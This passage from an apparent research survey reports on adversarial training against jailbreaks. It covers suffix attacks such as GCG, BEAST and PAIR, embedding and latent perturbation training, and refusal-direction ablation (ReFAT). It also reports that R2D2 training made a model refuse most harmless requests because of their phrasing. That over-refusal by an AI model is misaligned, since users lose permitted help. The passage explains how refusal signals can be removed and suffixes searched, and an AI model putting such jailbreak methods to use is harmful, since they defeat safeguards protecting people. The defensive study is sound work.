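| Mistral-7B | 20 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
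| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Adversarial training on 20-token suffixes protected all three models against suffixes of 120 tokens. On Vicuna-7B, this training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for training on 50-token suffixes. The trained models became less useful, but a judge still rated their answers about as good as or better than those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

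Across the five smaller models, the success rate of GCG rose with √M_test / M_train, with correlations above 0.7. This is weak evidence for the square root, because M_test / M_train would rise and fall in many of the same cases. The results for Vicuna-13B distinguish the two ratios better. M_test / M_train is the same for training on 5 tokens and testing on 20 as for training on 20 and testing on 80, but the success rates were 30% and 6%. √M_test / M_train is the same for training and testing on 5 tokens as for training on 20 and testing on 80, and those success rates were closer, at 11% and 6%. The square root fits better, but neither ratio predicts that the success rate hardly depends on test length after training on 20 tokens.

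The rule is less reliable when the search method changes too. For BEAST and another suffix attack, GCQ, the correlation was significant in only some of the models. Training on longer suffixes sometimes reduced robustness. On Mistral-7B, BEAST succeeded 8% to 13% of the time after GCG training on 20 tokens and 12% to 22% after training on 30. Against PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, training on 5 tokens cut the success rate on Vicuna-7B from 84% to 53%, and training on 50 tokens cut it to 55%.

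The theorem would apply to chat models only if deep nonlinear networks responded to extra tokens much as one linear layer responds to extra examples. Training would also have to come close to the best solution, but Fu and colleagues adjusted only part of each model's attention layers for 125 steps. The theory limits the suffix to a length comparable with the rest of the prompt, but a harmful request is often a single sentence. The attacker in the theory only has to cause a large numerical error, while a jailbreak has to produce a particular kind of answer. The square-root rule is therefore best treated as an empirical pattern for suffix attacks on models of this size.

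Fu and colleagues found that training on short suffixes still worked on a larger model, Vicuna-13B. But Vicuna-13B is less than twice the size of the other models, so its results are weak evidence on whether larger chat models withstand longer suffixes than smaller ones do when both are trained on suffixes of the same length.

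## Language classifiers of different sizes under new attacks

Howe and colleagues tested language classifiers of different sizes against several attacks absent from their training. The largest classifier was about 1,500 times the size of the smallest, a far wider range than that of Fu and colleagues' chat models. Nobody else has measured carryover across model sizes so directly. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper, reported that protection carried over better in larger models. But in the final version, published at ICML in 2025, protection carried over clearly better in larger models for only one of five new attacks.

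### Models, tasks and scoring

Howe and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Pythia, a family of language models all trained on the same text with the same procedure, so differences between sizes don't come from differences in data. They replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a small layer that chooses between two classes, which gave classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They repeated much of the work with Qwen2.5, a newer family, at sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The effect of size is harder to isolate in Qwen2.5, because they estimate that the smallest model was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on about 10.5 trillion.

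They fine-tuned the models on six tasks, three of which supply nearly all the results on new attacks:

- Spam: is this email spam?
- IMDB: is this film review positive or negative?
- Harmless: in which of two conversations does the assistant behave less harmfully?

A two-class classifier that guessed at random under attack would be wrong half the time, so an attack success rate far above 50% means the attacker is steering it to the wrong answer, not just confusing it.

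Before adversarial training, larger Pythia models tended to resist GCG better, but the trend was weak, so size alone is not reliable protection. Starting from a slightly earlier pretraining checkpoint or changing a random seed could alter robustness as much as a tenfold change in size. Each Pythia size comes from a single pretraining run, so a difference between two neighbouring sizes is weak evidence of an effect of size.

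### Three ways to choose the inserted tokens

Every attack inserts a string of tokens into the prompt, but the attacks differ in how they choose the tokens. GCG and the random-token attack use ten tokens, while BEAST adds one token per iteration and ran for 25 iterations. In training, the string always goes at the end of the text, just before the word that prompts the model to answer.

GCG starts from an arbitrary string and improves it step by step:

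1. It uses the gradient of the loss to estimate which replacement tokens would do the most damage.
2. It shortlists 256 replacements for each of the ten positions, or 2,560 possible single-token changes.
3. It runs the classifier on 128 of them.
4. It keeps the most damaging one and repeats.

After 128 iterations, GCG has tried about 16,000 strings, each close to the best one found so far.

The random-token attack replaces all ten tokens with random ones and repeats this until the classifier makes a mistake or the budget runs out. Each try is independent of the earlier ones. Because a try takes far less compute than a GCG iteration, Howe and colleagues allowed the attack up to 2,048 tries in training.

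BEAST builds its string token by token, keeping the most damaging of the continuations that a language model generates. A classifier can't generate tokens, so Howe and colleagues used a separate small model of the same family for this. BEAST was weaker than GCG in their experiments, but its strings are harder to spot. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, in a sliding window of ten tokens over 21 examples. BEAST raised the highest perplexity in only two of them.

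### The training loop

Adversarial training starts from a classifier already fine-tuned on ordinary text. Each round has three steps:

1. Attack 200 training examples and add them, with their correct labels, to a growing pool.
2. Put together 1,000 examples for this round, up to 800 from the pool and the rest from 20,000 unaltered ones.
3. Train on these 1,000 examples and save a copy of the model for testing.

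From the fourth round on, four fifths of the training examples are attacked ones. Howe and colleagues rank the pool to favour examples that are recent and that the model still gets badly wrong. An example about 140 places lower in the ranking is half as likely to enter the round.

GCG's search grows from 8 iterations to 64 during training, because an attack of fixed strength soon stops finding mistakes. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds, models with a billion parameters for 8, and the largest models for 5, to make the compute spent on each size more similar. As a result, the smallest model was given 12,000 attacked examples and the largest 1,000.

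This schedule also makes rounds hard to compare between models. The attack reaches 64 iterations in a model's last round, however many rounds there are, so in round 5 the largest model trains against 64 iterations and the smallest against about 13. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness, which may be partly because they faced stronger attacks in each round. That can't be the whole reason, because larger models also learned faster in the workshop experiments, where every size had the same number of rounds and the same 10-iteration attack.

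### Harder search and different search

The table lists the five tests of carryover in the final version. Training always placed the tokens at the end of the text.

| Training attack | Test attack | What is new | Role of model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 iterations | GCG, 128 iterations | Strength | All sizes improve at similar rates |
| GCG | BEAST | Search method and string length | No advantage or disadvantage |
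| Random tokens | GCG, 128 iterations | Search method and strength | Small models gain more |
| GCG | GCG, 90% of the way through | Position | Large models keep most of their robustness, small ones gain slowly or plateau |
| GCG | GCG, at the front | Position | No size is reliably protected |

Doubling the GCG attack's search did not break models of any size. Larger Pythia models started out more robust and stayed ahead, but their advantage did not grow. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes hardly differed in robustness.

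Training on GCG also gave strong protection against BEAST at every size. Much of this is probably because both attacks add their tokens to the end of the text and GCG was the stronger attack. But BEAST's strings were longer than the ten tokens used in training, so the protection extended somewhat beyond the training attack's perturbation set, as it did against longer suffixes in Fu and colleagues' chat models. The protection also can't have come only from detecting text that is improbable under a language model, because BEAST's strings are often not unusually improbable.

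Robustness carried over much less from a weak attack to a strong one. Training on random tokens reduced GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped larger models less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models start with such poor defences that learning something simple about unexpected text at the end of an input already helps, while large models have to learn something more sophisticated to bring the attack's success rate below 50%.

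The models' different starting points make this comparison hard to interpret, because a model that attacks defeat 95% of the time has more room to improve. Comparing odds is one way to account for this. A fall from 95% to 75% cuts the attacker's odds from 19 to 1 to 3 to 1, or about sixfold. The same cut would take a model from 80% to 39%. Howe and colleagues note that most models never got below 50%, so the large ones probably gained less by this measure too, unless they also started near 100%. They advise caution about the size comparison, and it is safer to conclude that training on random tokens gives models of any size little robustness to GCG. Similarly, training on random noise gave Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifiers almost no robustness to worst-case changes.

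### Moving the tokens

An attacker can keep using GCG but insert the ten tokens at a different position. Howe and colleagues tried inserting them 90% of the way through the part of the prompt that varies between examples, which in a 300-token email leaves 30 tokens of ordinary text after them. They also tried inserting them at the front. The table above gives both results for Pythia on Spam.

The results on IMDB and Harmless followed a broadly similar pattern, but the model size needed to withstand the move to 90% depends on the task. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, withstood it on Spam but not on Harmless, which is much harder. Pythia models of about that size also withstood it on Spam.

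So there is no fixed size at which carryover to a new position begins. Size may partly be a proxy for how well a model can do the task. A model that can barely tell which of two conversations is more harmful probably classifies many examples by a narrow margin, so a slightly unfamiliar attack may be enough to change its answers. Howe and colleagues did not test this, but one could compare models of different sizes that are equally accurate on unattacked text.

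Position probably matters because Pythia and Qwen2.5 process text from left to right, so the internal representation of each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Ten tokens at the end leave the representation of the email unchanged and can interfere only with the last step, where the classifier produces its answer. A model can resist the attack by giving little weight to odd tokens there. Ten tokens inserted 90% of the way through also affect how the model represents the last tenth of the email, and ten tokens at the front can affect all of it. Learning to ignore strange endings would then help against any search method at the end, help somewhat at 90% and not help at the front, which is roughly what happened.

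### What a new position does to the balance of compute

Howe and colleagues also asked how much more an attacker has to spend when the defender trains for longer. They express both costs as a share of the compute used in pretraining. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. Every Pythia model saw about 300 billion tokens, so its pretraining took about

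6 × N × 300 billion = 1.8 × 10¹² × N

operations. Running the model once over n tokens takes about 2Nn. The number of parameters cancels when one divides the second figure by the first, so a given number of attack iterations costs the same share of pretraining at every size. On this scale, a little adversarial training goes a long way. On Spam, an attack costing a millionth of pretraining compute succeeded about 50% of the time before adversarial training. After training worth 0.001% of pretraining compute, it succeeded less than 10% of the time.

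The measure of balance is the compute an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of inputs. At a fixed model size, the attacker's cost rises more slowly than the defender's, so doubling the adversarial training less than doubles the cost of the attack. If the relation were a power law, it would look like this:

attack compute = c × (defence compute)^s, with s below 1

If s were 0.5, a value invented for illustration, four times as much training would mean the attacker needed twice as much compute. The exponent is even smaller when the attacker moves the tokens to the 90% position. If s were 0.25, four times as much training would increase the compute needed by about 41%. Training against tokens at the end of the prompt still gives some protection at the new position, but each additional unit of training adds less than it does against the original attack.

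Howe and colleagues argue that the trend across model sizes matters more in the long run than the slope at any one size. Larger models shift the whole curve in the defender's favour, and if that continues, attacks will eventually need more compute than defence. This is an extrapolation from measurements that rest on few successful attacks. The test sets had 500 examples, so a success rate of 2% means at most ten successes, and Howe and colleagues interpolate between iterations to find where the rate crosses 2%. The comparison also sets compute that the defender uses once against the compute needed to attack a single input. An attacker has to repeat that work for every email unless they find a string they can reuse.

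Attacks that insert the string at the front also take more computation. A left-to-right model can store its work on all the tokens before the inserted string and reuse it for every candidate. With a 300-token email, each candidate requires fresh processing of about 10 tokens if the string is at the end, 40 if it is at 90% and 310 if it is at the front. This helps the defender only by slowing the attack, and better hardware or more time would offset it. Because of the extra computation, Howe and colleagues ran the test at the front with only one random seed.

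### Whether larger models really generalise better

In experiments by Howe and colleagues, larger Pythia models were usually harder to attack, but they already had this advantage before adversarial training, and it did not grow under a longer search or under BEAST. After random-token training, small models gained more. Larger models' robustness carried over better only when the attack tokens moved, and only as far as the 90% position. These results are too narrow to support the paper's conclusion that larger models seem generally better suited to changes in an attack's strength, method or threat model.

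The evidence for that one advantage is fairly good. All sizes improved at similar rates when the tokens stayed at the end, but the small models improved more slowly than the large ones when the tokens moved to the 90% position. Both tests used the same trained models, so a head start for the large models can't explain the difference. A head start would have produced a constant gap, as it did with the longer search.

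The unequal number of rounds is harder to rule out. The small models trained on 12,000 attacked examples instead of 1,000, but all 12,000 had the inserted string in the same place. The extra training should have favoured the small models if it improved robustness generally, which would make the large models' result more impressive. But heavier training can also fit a model more closely to the attack it sees, and this could partly explain the small models' plateau. Kang and colleagues found such an effect in image classifiers, where training with larger l-infinity budgets made the models worse against other distortions. Giving every size the same number of rounds, with the same attack strength in each, would separate this effect from that of model size.

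There is also no comparison with models trained directly on the 90% position, so nobody can calculate how much of the achievable protection carries over. Small models might learn to resist tokens at 90% when training includes them, which would make their poor result a failure of carryover. But if they can't learn this well even with direct training, they may keep as large a share of the achievable protection as the large models do.

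Howe and colleagues argue that carryover to new threat models also improves with scale, but that attacks at the front of the input differ too much from the training attack for models of present sizes to resist. They may be right, but models of every size failed this test, so the results show no trend with scale to extrapolate, and they come from a single seed. If the models fail because early tokens affect the representation of everything after them, adding parameters might not help much, but putting attacked tokens at varied positions in training might.

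It is uncertain how far these results apply to chat models. A classifier has one correct answer, and an attacker only has to make it give a different one. Attacking a chat model means getting a long and useful harmful reply, though the attacker can reword the whole request instead of inserting ten tokens. Howe and colleagues' first results on chat versions of Qwen2.5 looked similar to those on classifiers, but they adversarially trained only the classifiers.

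### How the conclusion changed after the workshop version

The claim that small models gain more from random-token training is the opposite of the workshop paper's most striking result. Both versions train models on random tokens and test them with GCG, but under quite different conditions.

| | Workshop version (2024) | Final version (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia sizes in adversarial training | 7.6 to 909 million | 7.6 million to 11.6 billion |
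| Random-token tries per example in training | 10 | 1,024 rising to 2,048 |
| Rounds of random-token training | Up to 10, the same for every size | 5 to 250, depending on size |
| GCG iterations in testing | 10 | 128 |
| Small models | GCG still succeeds about 70% of the time or more after 10 rounds | From above 95% to below 75% |
| Large models | Below 25% after 4 rounds | Gain less than small models |

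In 2024, robustness from adversarial training seemed to carry over to new attacks only in models with more than about 100 million parameters. The workshop paper compares this with abilities that appear only in sufficiently large models, and suggests that further scaling could make robustness carry over to a wider variety of attacks.

The strength of the test attack probably explains much of the reversal. GCG changes one token per iteration, so ten iterations are just enough to replace each of the ten tokens once. A large model that is somewhat harder to attack from the start may resist such a short search even if adversarial training did little to protect it against GCG, and then fail when the search runs for 128 iterations. Weak test attacks seem to have made carryover look better than it was here, as they did between image norms. The models, the number of rounds and the training attack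 also changed between the two versions, so comparing them doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The proposed explanation also changed between the workshop and final versions. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), a post about the workshop results, suggested that large models learn an abstract rule that small models can't grasp, such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious. The final version treats noticing unexpected endings as a simple lesson that helps small models but is too crude to help large ones. Nearly the same rule is thus used to explain opposite results. Neither version examines the models' internals to see whether they use it, so both explanations are guesses.

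The results on stronger search changed in a similar way between the workshop and final experiments, though less sharply. In the workshop experiments on IMDB, models trained against 10 iterations of GCG were tested against 30. The attack's success rate levelled off at about 50% after ten rounds of adversarial training for the smaller models. For the larger ones, it reached that level after three rounds and ended below 20%. Howe and colleagues took this as a sign that robustness carries over better in large models. In the final experiments, which used more model sizes and a longer search, the larger models kept their initial lead and all sizes improved at a similar rate.

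### Later results on position, size and kind of attack

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) repeats the position test with a different defence, LAT-ReFT, which adjusts the model's internal state in a window at the end of the input. The test uses a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on IMDB and the same three positions for ten GCG tokens. The table gives GCG's success rate in per cent.

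| Position of the tokens | No defence | LAT-ReFT |
|---|---|---|
| End | 97 | 26 |
| 90% of the way through | 58 | 34 |
| Front | 26 | 24 |

The defence removes about 73% of successful attacks at the end, 41% at the 90% position and 8% at the front. Protection again weakens with distance from where the defence acts. But this defence is designed to act only near the end, so the result does not independently confirm the pattern for ordinary adversarial training.

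Attack tokens placed at the front fooled the undefended model only 26% of the time, so there was little for a defence to prevent. The paper attributes this to the classifier reading its answer from the final position, which earlier tokens can influence only indirectly. A failure of robustness to carry over to attacks at the front may therefore matter less in practice than it sounds, at least for a short string and a modest search. Howe and colleagues' attack may have been stronger, so the 26% does not transfer directly to their models.

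Size makes a clearer difference in some later results on chat models, but again only for some attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, the chat version of the same family, none of them adversarially trained. It compared GCG with PAIR, which rewrites the request, and JailBroken, which wraps the request in ready-made templates such as a role-play or an encoded message. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in HarmBench on which each attack succeeded within ten steps.

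| Model size (billions) | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 3 | 81 | 97 | 98 |
| 7 | 73 | 97 | 94 |

The compute needed to reach a 50% success rate rose about 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest for GCG, but only 2.8-fold for JailBroken. Some of that increase arises because larger models take more compute to run. The success rates, which aren't affected by this, show that the larger models were harder to break by gradient search but barely harder to break with templates. Ten steps is a very short GCG search, and the workshop results show how misleading such a short search can be. Even so, someone who had tested only GCG would have concluded that size makes chat models safer in general, when the attack that needed the least compute still worked 94% of the time on the largest of the three.

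Adversarial training also does not reliably protect models that output a score against new kinds of attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers rerankers, which order search results, and reward models, which grade other models' answers. Training them against PGD, or against the token-swapping attacks GCG and HotFlip, did not reliably help against content injection, which inserts material into the text instead of swapping tokens. Training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent protection, and for rerankers it sometimes made token swapping more effective.

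## Chat models trained on perturbed internal activations

Attacks on text take much longer to compute than attacks on images. An image attacker can change every pixel slightly in the harmful direction, but a text attacker has to swap whole tokens, and gradients only estimate what a swap will do. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG takes about 20 minutes to attack one prompt on a model with 7 billion parameters, and adversarial training needs thousands of attacked prompts.

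Attacking the numbers inside a chat model takes less compute than attacking its text input. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and updates that list layer by layer. These internal values, or activations, can change by any small amount, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. Researchers also hope that very different jailbreaks cause similar changes inside the model, so that training on such changes would protect against many jailbreaks at once. Nearly all the experiments use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the effect of model size.

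### Training on GCG suffixes

HarmBench is a collection of 510 harmful requests with a standard way of scoring attacks. Mazeika and colleagues used it to test R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which saves time by reusing attacked prompts. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 prompts and updates them as the model changes:

1. Pick eight prompts from the pool and improve each suffix with five GCG steps against the current model.
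2. Train the model to refuse these prompts and to avoid the harmful answer that GCG was aiming for.
3. Train on ordinary conversations in the same step, so that the model stays useful.
4. Every 50 steps, reset a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied.

The loss on an attacked prompt is

−log p(refusal) − log(1 − p(harmful answer))

where each p is the probability that the model gives to that text under attack.

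Mazeika and colleagues adversarially trained the base version of Mistral 7B with R2D2 and compared it with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base without adversarial training. GCG succeeded 69.5% of the time on Zephyr and 5.5% on the R2D2 model. Four other attacks that search for tokens succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on the R2D2 model. But PAIR, which rewrites the request, still succeeded 48.0% of the time, compared with 58.8% on Zephyr. TAP, which explores several lines of rewriting at once, succeeded 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.5% on Zephyr.

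With jailbreak templates written by people, compliance with harmful requests fell from 66.0% for Zephyr to 13.6% for the R2D2 model. Without any attack, the rates were already about 66% and 14.2%. Since the templates added nothing in either case, the fall only shows that R2D2 taught the model to refuse and can't be counted as carryover to this attack.

This refusal training worked less well on requests that came with a document or other background. With no attack, the R2D2 model complied with 48% of these requests, compared with 1% of the short, self-contained ones.

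The R2D2 model also refused 57.5% of the 40 harmless commands that Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) gave it in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. The commands were written in the style of HarmBench's harmful ones. The model refused "Tell me a story" but answered a politer version. It had apparently learned, in part, to refuse requests because of their phrasing.

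### Perturbing the token embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether training on perturbed embeddings protects a model against attacks on text. Their attacker takes a harmful request x and adds a change δ to the embedding of each token, with a limit on its l2 length. The limit ranges from 5% to 30% of the average embedding's length, depending on the model. Each of ten steps moves δ in the direction that makes a chosen harmful answer more likely:

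δ ← δ + α × sign(gradient of log p(harmful answer | x + δ))

The altered embeddings usually match no real token, so no user could type the attacked prompt.

The method, called CAT, then trains the model to minimise

−½ log p(refusal | x + δ) + ½ log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(useful answer | ordinary request)

The second term could fall without limit, and a model trained to keep lowering it also stops answering ordinary requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore almost switch the term off once the harmful answer is sufficiently unlikely.

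A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model being trained, p, with the original model, p₀:

h = log [p(refusal | x + δ) / p₀(refusal | x)] − log [p(harmful answer | x + δ) / p₀(harmful answer | x)]

The loss is (h − 1/(2β))². With the usual β of 0.25, the target for h is 2. The trained model under attack should therefore favour refusal over the harmful answer about 7.4 times (e²) as strongly as the original model does without an attack. Because the target is fixed, the loss does not reward the model for going further and refusing everything.

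Training on perturbed embeddings does not guarantee robustness to text attacks. Replacing a token with an unrelated one usually changes its embedding by more than the training limit allows, and a GCG suffix adds tokens that the perturbed prompt doesn't contain. Any protection against GCG or PAIR has therefore carried over from training on a different set of perturbations.

On Gemma 2B, CAPO cut GCG's success rate from 70% to 17.5%. The same training without perturbations lowered it by only 2.5 points, so the perturbations account for nearly all of the reduction. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value implies that they calculated it from just four versions of Gemma.

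CAPO and CAT require much less computation than R2D2, but the size of the difference depends on the training settings assumed for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 needs 299 times as many runs of the model as CAPO, and by their figures it needs about 700 times as many as CAT. They assume that R2D2 trains for 2,000 steps with 32 attacked prompts each, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 steps with eight. With the latter settings, R2D2 would need about 19 times as many runs as CAPO and 44 times as many as CAT.

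### Perturbing the hidden layers

Later layers represent a prompt more abstractly than the embeddings do. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue that a fault may be easier to trigger there, even when nobody can find an input that triggers it. Latent adversarial training (LAT) splits the model into an early part f and a late part g, and puts the attack between them:

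minimise over θ: sum over the data of [ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], with the size of δ at most ε

This method uses the objective of Mądry and colleagues but perturbs internal activations instead of inputs. Some of the perturbed activations could not arise from any real input, so the training set of attacks is too broad in some respects. The breadth is deliberate, because it may include the effects of attacks that the developer hasn't thought of.

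The clearest evidence comes from images. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and tested it on 18 distortions from Kaufmann and colleagues' collection, all unseen in training. They compared methods by the area under the curve that relates ordinary accuracy to robust accuracy. Latent adversarial training (LAT) improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Most of the networks trained on norm-bounded pixel attacks became less robust to the new distortions than they were before that training.

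LAT's advantage almost disappeared on text. When a classifier was trained to recognise descriptions of injuries and tested on misleading examples written by people, LAT's improvement was only 1.1% greater than the improvement from training on embeddings. Some of LAT's lead may come from extra tuning, because Casper and colleagues chose which layer to attack by comparing results across layers.

Under some settings, both LAT and ordinary adversarial training made a language model more responsive to a hidden trigger that the researchers had planted in it.

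### Steering the attack towards a harmful answer

Casper and colleagues' attacker only tries to increase the loss on the correct answer. The attacker in Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aims for a particular harmful answer ỹ instead:

minimise over δ: L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

The model then learns to refuse while the perturbation is in place. This targeted attack acts on the residual stream, the running list of values that every layer reads and updates. It perturbs four layers at once, each with its own l2 limit, and only at the prompt's positions. A separate penalty or some ordinary training keeps the model's behaviour on harmless conversations close to the original. Training against the untargeted attack protected about as well against some jailbreaks but much less well against others.

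Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with embedding attacks and tested the result on Llama-3-8B. GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. The success rate of prefilling, where the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. The true rates may be lower, because in some cases most of the answers the automatic judge counted as harmful may have been false alarms.

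Much of this protection didn't depend on the perturbations. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the model on harmful requests without them, making refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely, and got about 84% of the improvement against both GCG and prefilling. Against PAIR, this training raised the attack success rate to 14.3%, so the perturbations were essential there.

The whole method took about nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. On the earlier Llama-2-7B, it used about 1/36 as much GPU time as R2D2. GPU time measures the saving more directly than counts of model runs do.

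### Removing the refusal direction

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReFAT, which replaces the search for a harmful perturbation with a single calculation. The method builds on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the activations. At a given layer, this direction is the average activation at the last prompt token for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones.

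Let r be that difference scaled to length 1, and h the activations for a new prompt. An attacker with access to the model's internals can remove the refusal signal by computing

h′ = h − (r · h) r + m r

where m is the average value of r · h for harmless requests. With two dimensions, r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 5), the signal r · h is 7. Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6). If m is 1, the result is (1.4, 0.2), which has the strength of signal expected from a harmless request but is otherwise unchanged.

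Yu and colleagues first checked whether real jailbreaks do something similar. They used GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN (which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm) and a set of human-written templates. In three chat models, successful jailbreaks moved the activations against the refusal direction far more than expected by chance. When the researchers restored the refusal signal to its usual strength for harmful requests, all four attacks lost most of their success.

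They also argue that removing the refusal direction is close to the worst possible perturbation, but the evidence for this is weaker. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of equal length, and the version from the last few layers usually did the most damage. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the best of 99 random directions can do far less damage than one found by a gradient search.

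Training then works as follows:

1. Every four steps, recompute the refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because it shifts as the model learns.
2. For each harmful request, remove the direction from all layers with probability q, and train the model to refuse anyway.
3. Train on harmless requests without removing anything.

The loss is

−q log p(refusal | x, direction removed) − (1 − q) log p(refusal | x) − log p(useful answer | ordinary request)

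The training version leaves out the term m r for speed. The finished model runs normally, with its refusal direction in place, but it has had to learn other ways to recognise a harmful request.

ReFAT uses 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, while ordinary fine-tuning uses one of each. Yu and colleagues say R2D2 uses 1,700 times as many total passes as ReFAT, but that ratio holds only for forward passes. Counting forward and backward passes together, R2D2 uses about 1,000 times as many as ReFAT, and CAT and LAT each use nine times as many.

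### Results by training perturbation and test attack

The table gives success rates in per cent before and after training. The last column gives the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused. Xhonneux and colleagues used only 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests, so each request changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points. For R2D2 on Zephyr, "before" means the ordinary Zephyr model.

| Source | Model and size | What training perturbed | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests refused |
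|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux | Gemma, 2B | Embeddings (CAT) | 70 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 0 → 0 |
| Xhonneux | Gemma, 2B | Embeddings (CAPO) | 70 → 17.5 | 27.5 → 12.5 | 0 → 0 |
| Xhonneux | Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | Embeddings (CAT) | 25 → 5 | 40 → 40 | 2.5 → 35 |
| Xhonneux | Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | Embeddings (CAPO) | 25 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 2.5 → 10 |
| Xhonneux | Mistral, 7B | Embeddings (CAT) | 87.5 → 17.5 | 90 → 77.5 | 0 → 0 |
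| Xhonneux | Zephyr, 7B | Embeddings (CAT) | 75 → 5 | 87.5 → 10 | 0 → 1 |
| Xhonneux | Zephyr, 7B | GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 75 → 0 | 87.5 → 60 | 0 → 57.5 |
| Sheshadri | Llama-3, 8B | Nothing (refusal training) | 19.7 → 3.9 | 8.9 → 14.3 | 0 → 0 |
| Sheshadri | Llama-3, 8B | Embeddings and hidden layers | 19.7 → 0.9 | 8.9 → 3.3 | 0 → 0.2 |
| Yu | Llama-3, 8B | Nothing (refusal training) | 27.1 → 28.3 | 29.9 → 29.1 | 2.8 → 3.6 |
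| Yu | Llama-3, 8B | GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 27.1 → 22.5 | 29.9 → 19.4 | 2.8 → 9.8 |
| Yu | Llama-3, 8B | Embeddings (CAT) | 27.1 → 11.8 | 29.9 → 16.1 | 2.8 → 3.4 |
| Yu | Llama-3, 8B | Hidden layers (LAT) | 27.1 → 9.1 | 29.9 → 20.7 | 2.8 → 2.0 |
| Yu | Llama-3, 8B | Refusal direction (ReFAT) | 27.1 → 13.3 | 29.9 → 11.5 | 2.8 → 2.4 |
| Yu | Mistral, 7B | Nothing (refusal training) | 63.5 → 57.5 | 69.7 → 43.4 | 7.6 → 11.6 |
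| Yu | Mistral, 7B | GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 63.5 → 22.7 | 69.7 → 39.5 | 7.6 → 20.0 |
| Yu | Mistral, 7B | Embeddings (CAT) | 63.5 → 19.9 | 69.7 → 45.7 | 7.6 → 16.4 |
| Yu | Mistral, 7B | Refusal direction (ReFAT) | 63.5 → 16.6 | 69.7 → 21.8 | 7.6 → 11.6 |
| Yu | Gemma, 7B | Nothing (refusal training) | 61.4 → 54.7 | 38.4 → 29.5 | 10.8 → 11.6 |
| Yu | Gemma, 7B | Embeddings (CAT) | 61.4 → 14.9 | 38.4 → 14.8 | 10.8 → 12.1 |
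| Yu | Gemma, 7B | Refusal direction (ReFAT) | 61.4 → 11.6 | 38.4 → 8.8 | 10.8 → 11.3 |

The sources used different requests and judges, so their success rates can be compared only within a single source. The harmless requests also differ. Yu and colleagues used harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are a harder test than asking for a story, and ReFAT's training data included 150 examples of this kind.

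Training on internal perturbations protects well against GCG. In Yu and colleagues' results for Mistral, CAT reduced GCG's success rate by 43.6 points, while R2D2, which trains on GCG itself, reduced it by 40.8. Dividing CAT's reduction by R2D2's gives a transfer share of about 107%. As in the image experiments, a share above 100% mainly suggests that the direct training was weak. R2D2 improves each suffix by only five GCG steps at a time, and Fu and colleagues protected a Mistral model better by using longer searches during training.

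Protection against PAIR is less reliable. On Mistral, refusal training without any attacker lowered PAIR's success rate to 43.4%, and CAT did no better. Xhonneux and colleagues also saw little improvement on Mistral, although CAT worked very well on Zephyr, which comes from the same base model. They used a larger perturbation limit for Zephyr, and the two models had different chat training. Either difference could explain why the results differed.

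ReFAT is the most consistent of the methods against PAIR. With ReFAT, the average attack success rate across GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and the human templates was 7.8% on Llama-3, 18.4% on Mistral and 9.2% on Gemma, compared with 9.2%, 27.0% and 12.0% with CAT. Yu and colleagues tested LAT only on Llama-3, where the average was 9.0% and LAT did better than ReFAT against GCG and AutoDAN. ReFAT's advantage is clear on Mistral and small on the other two models.

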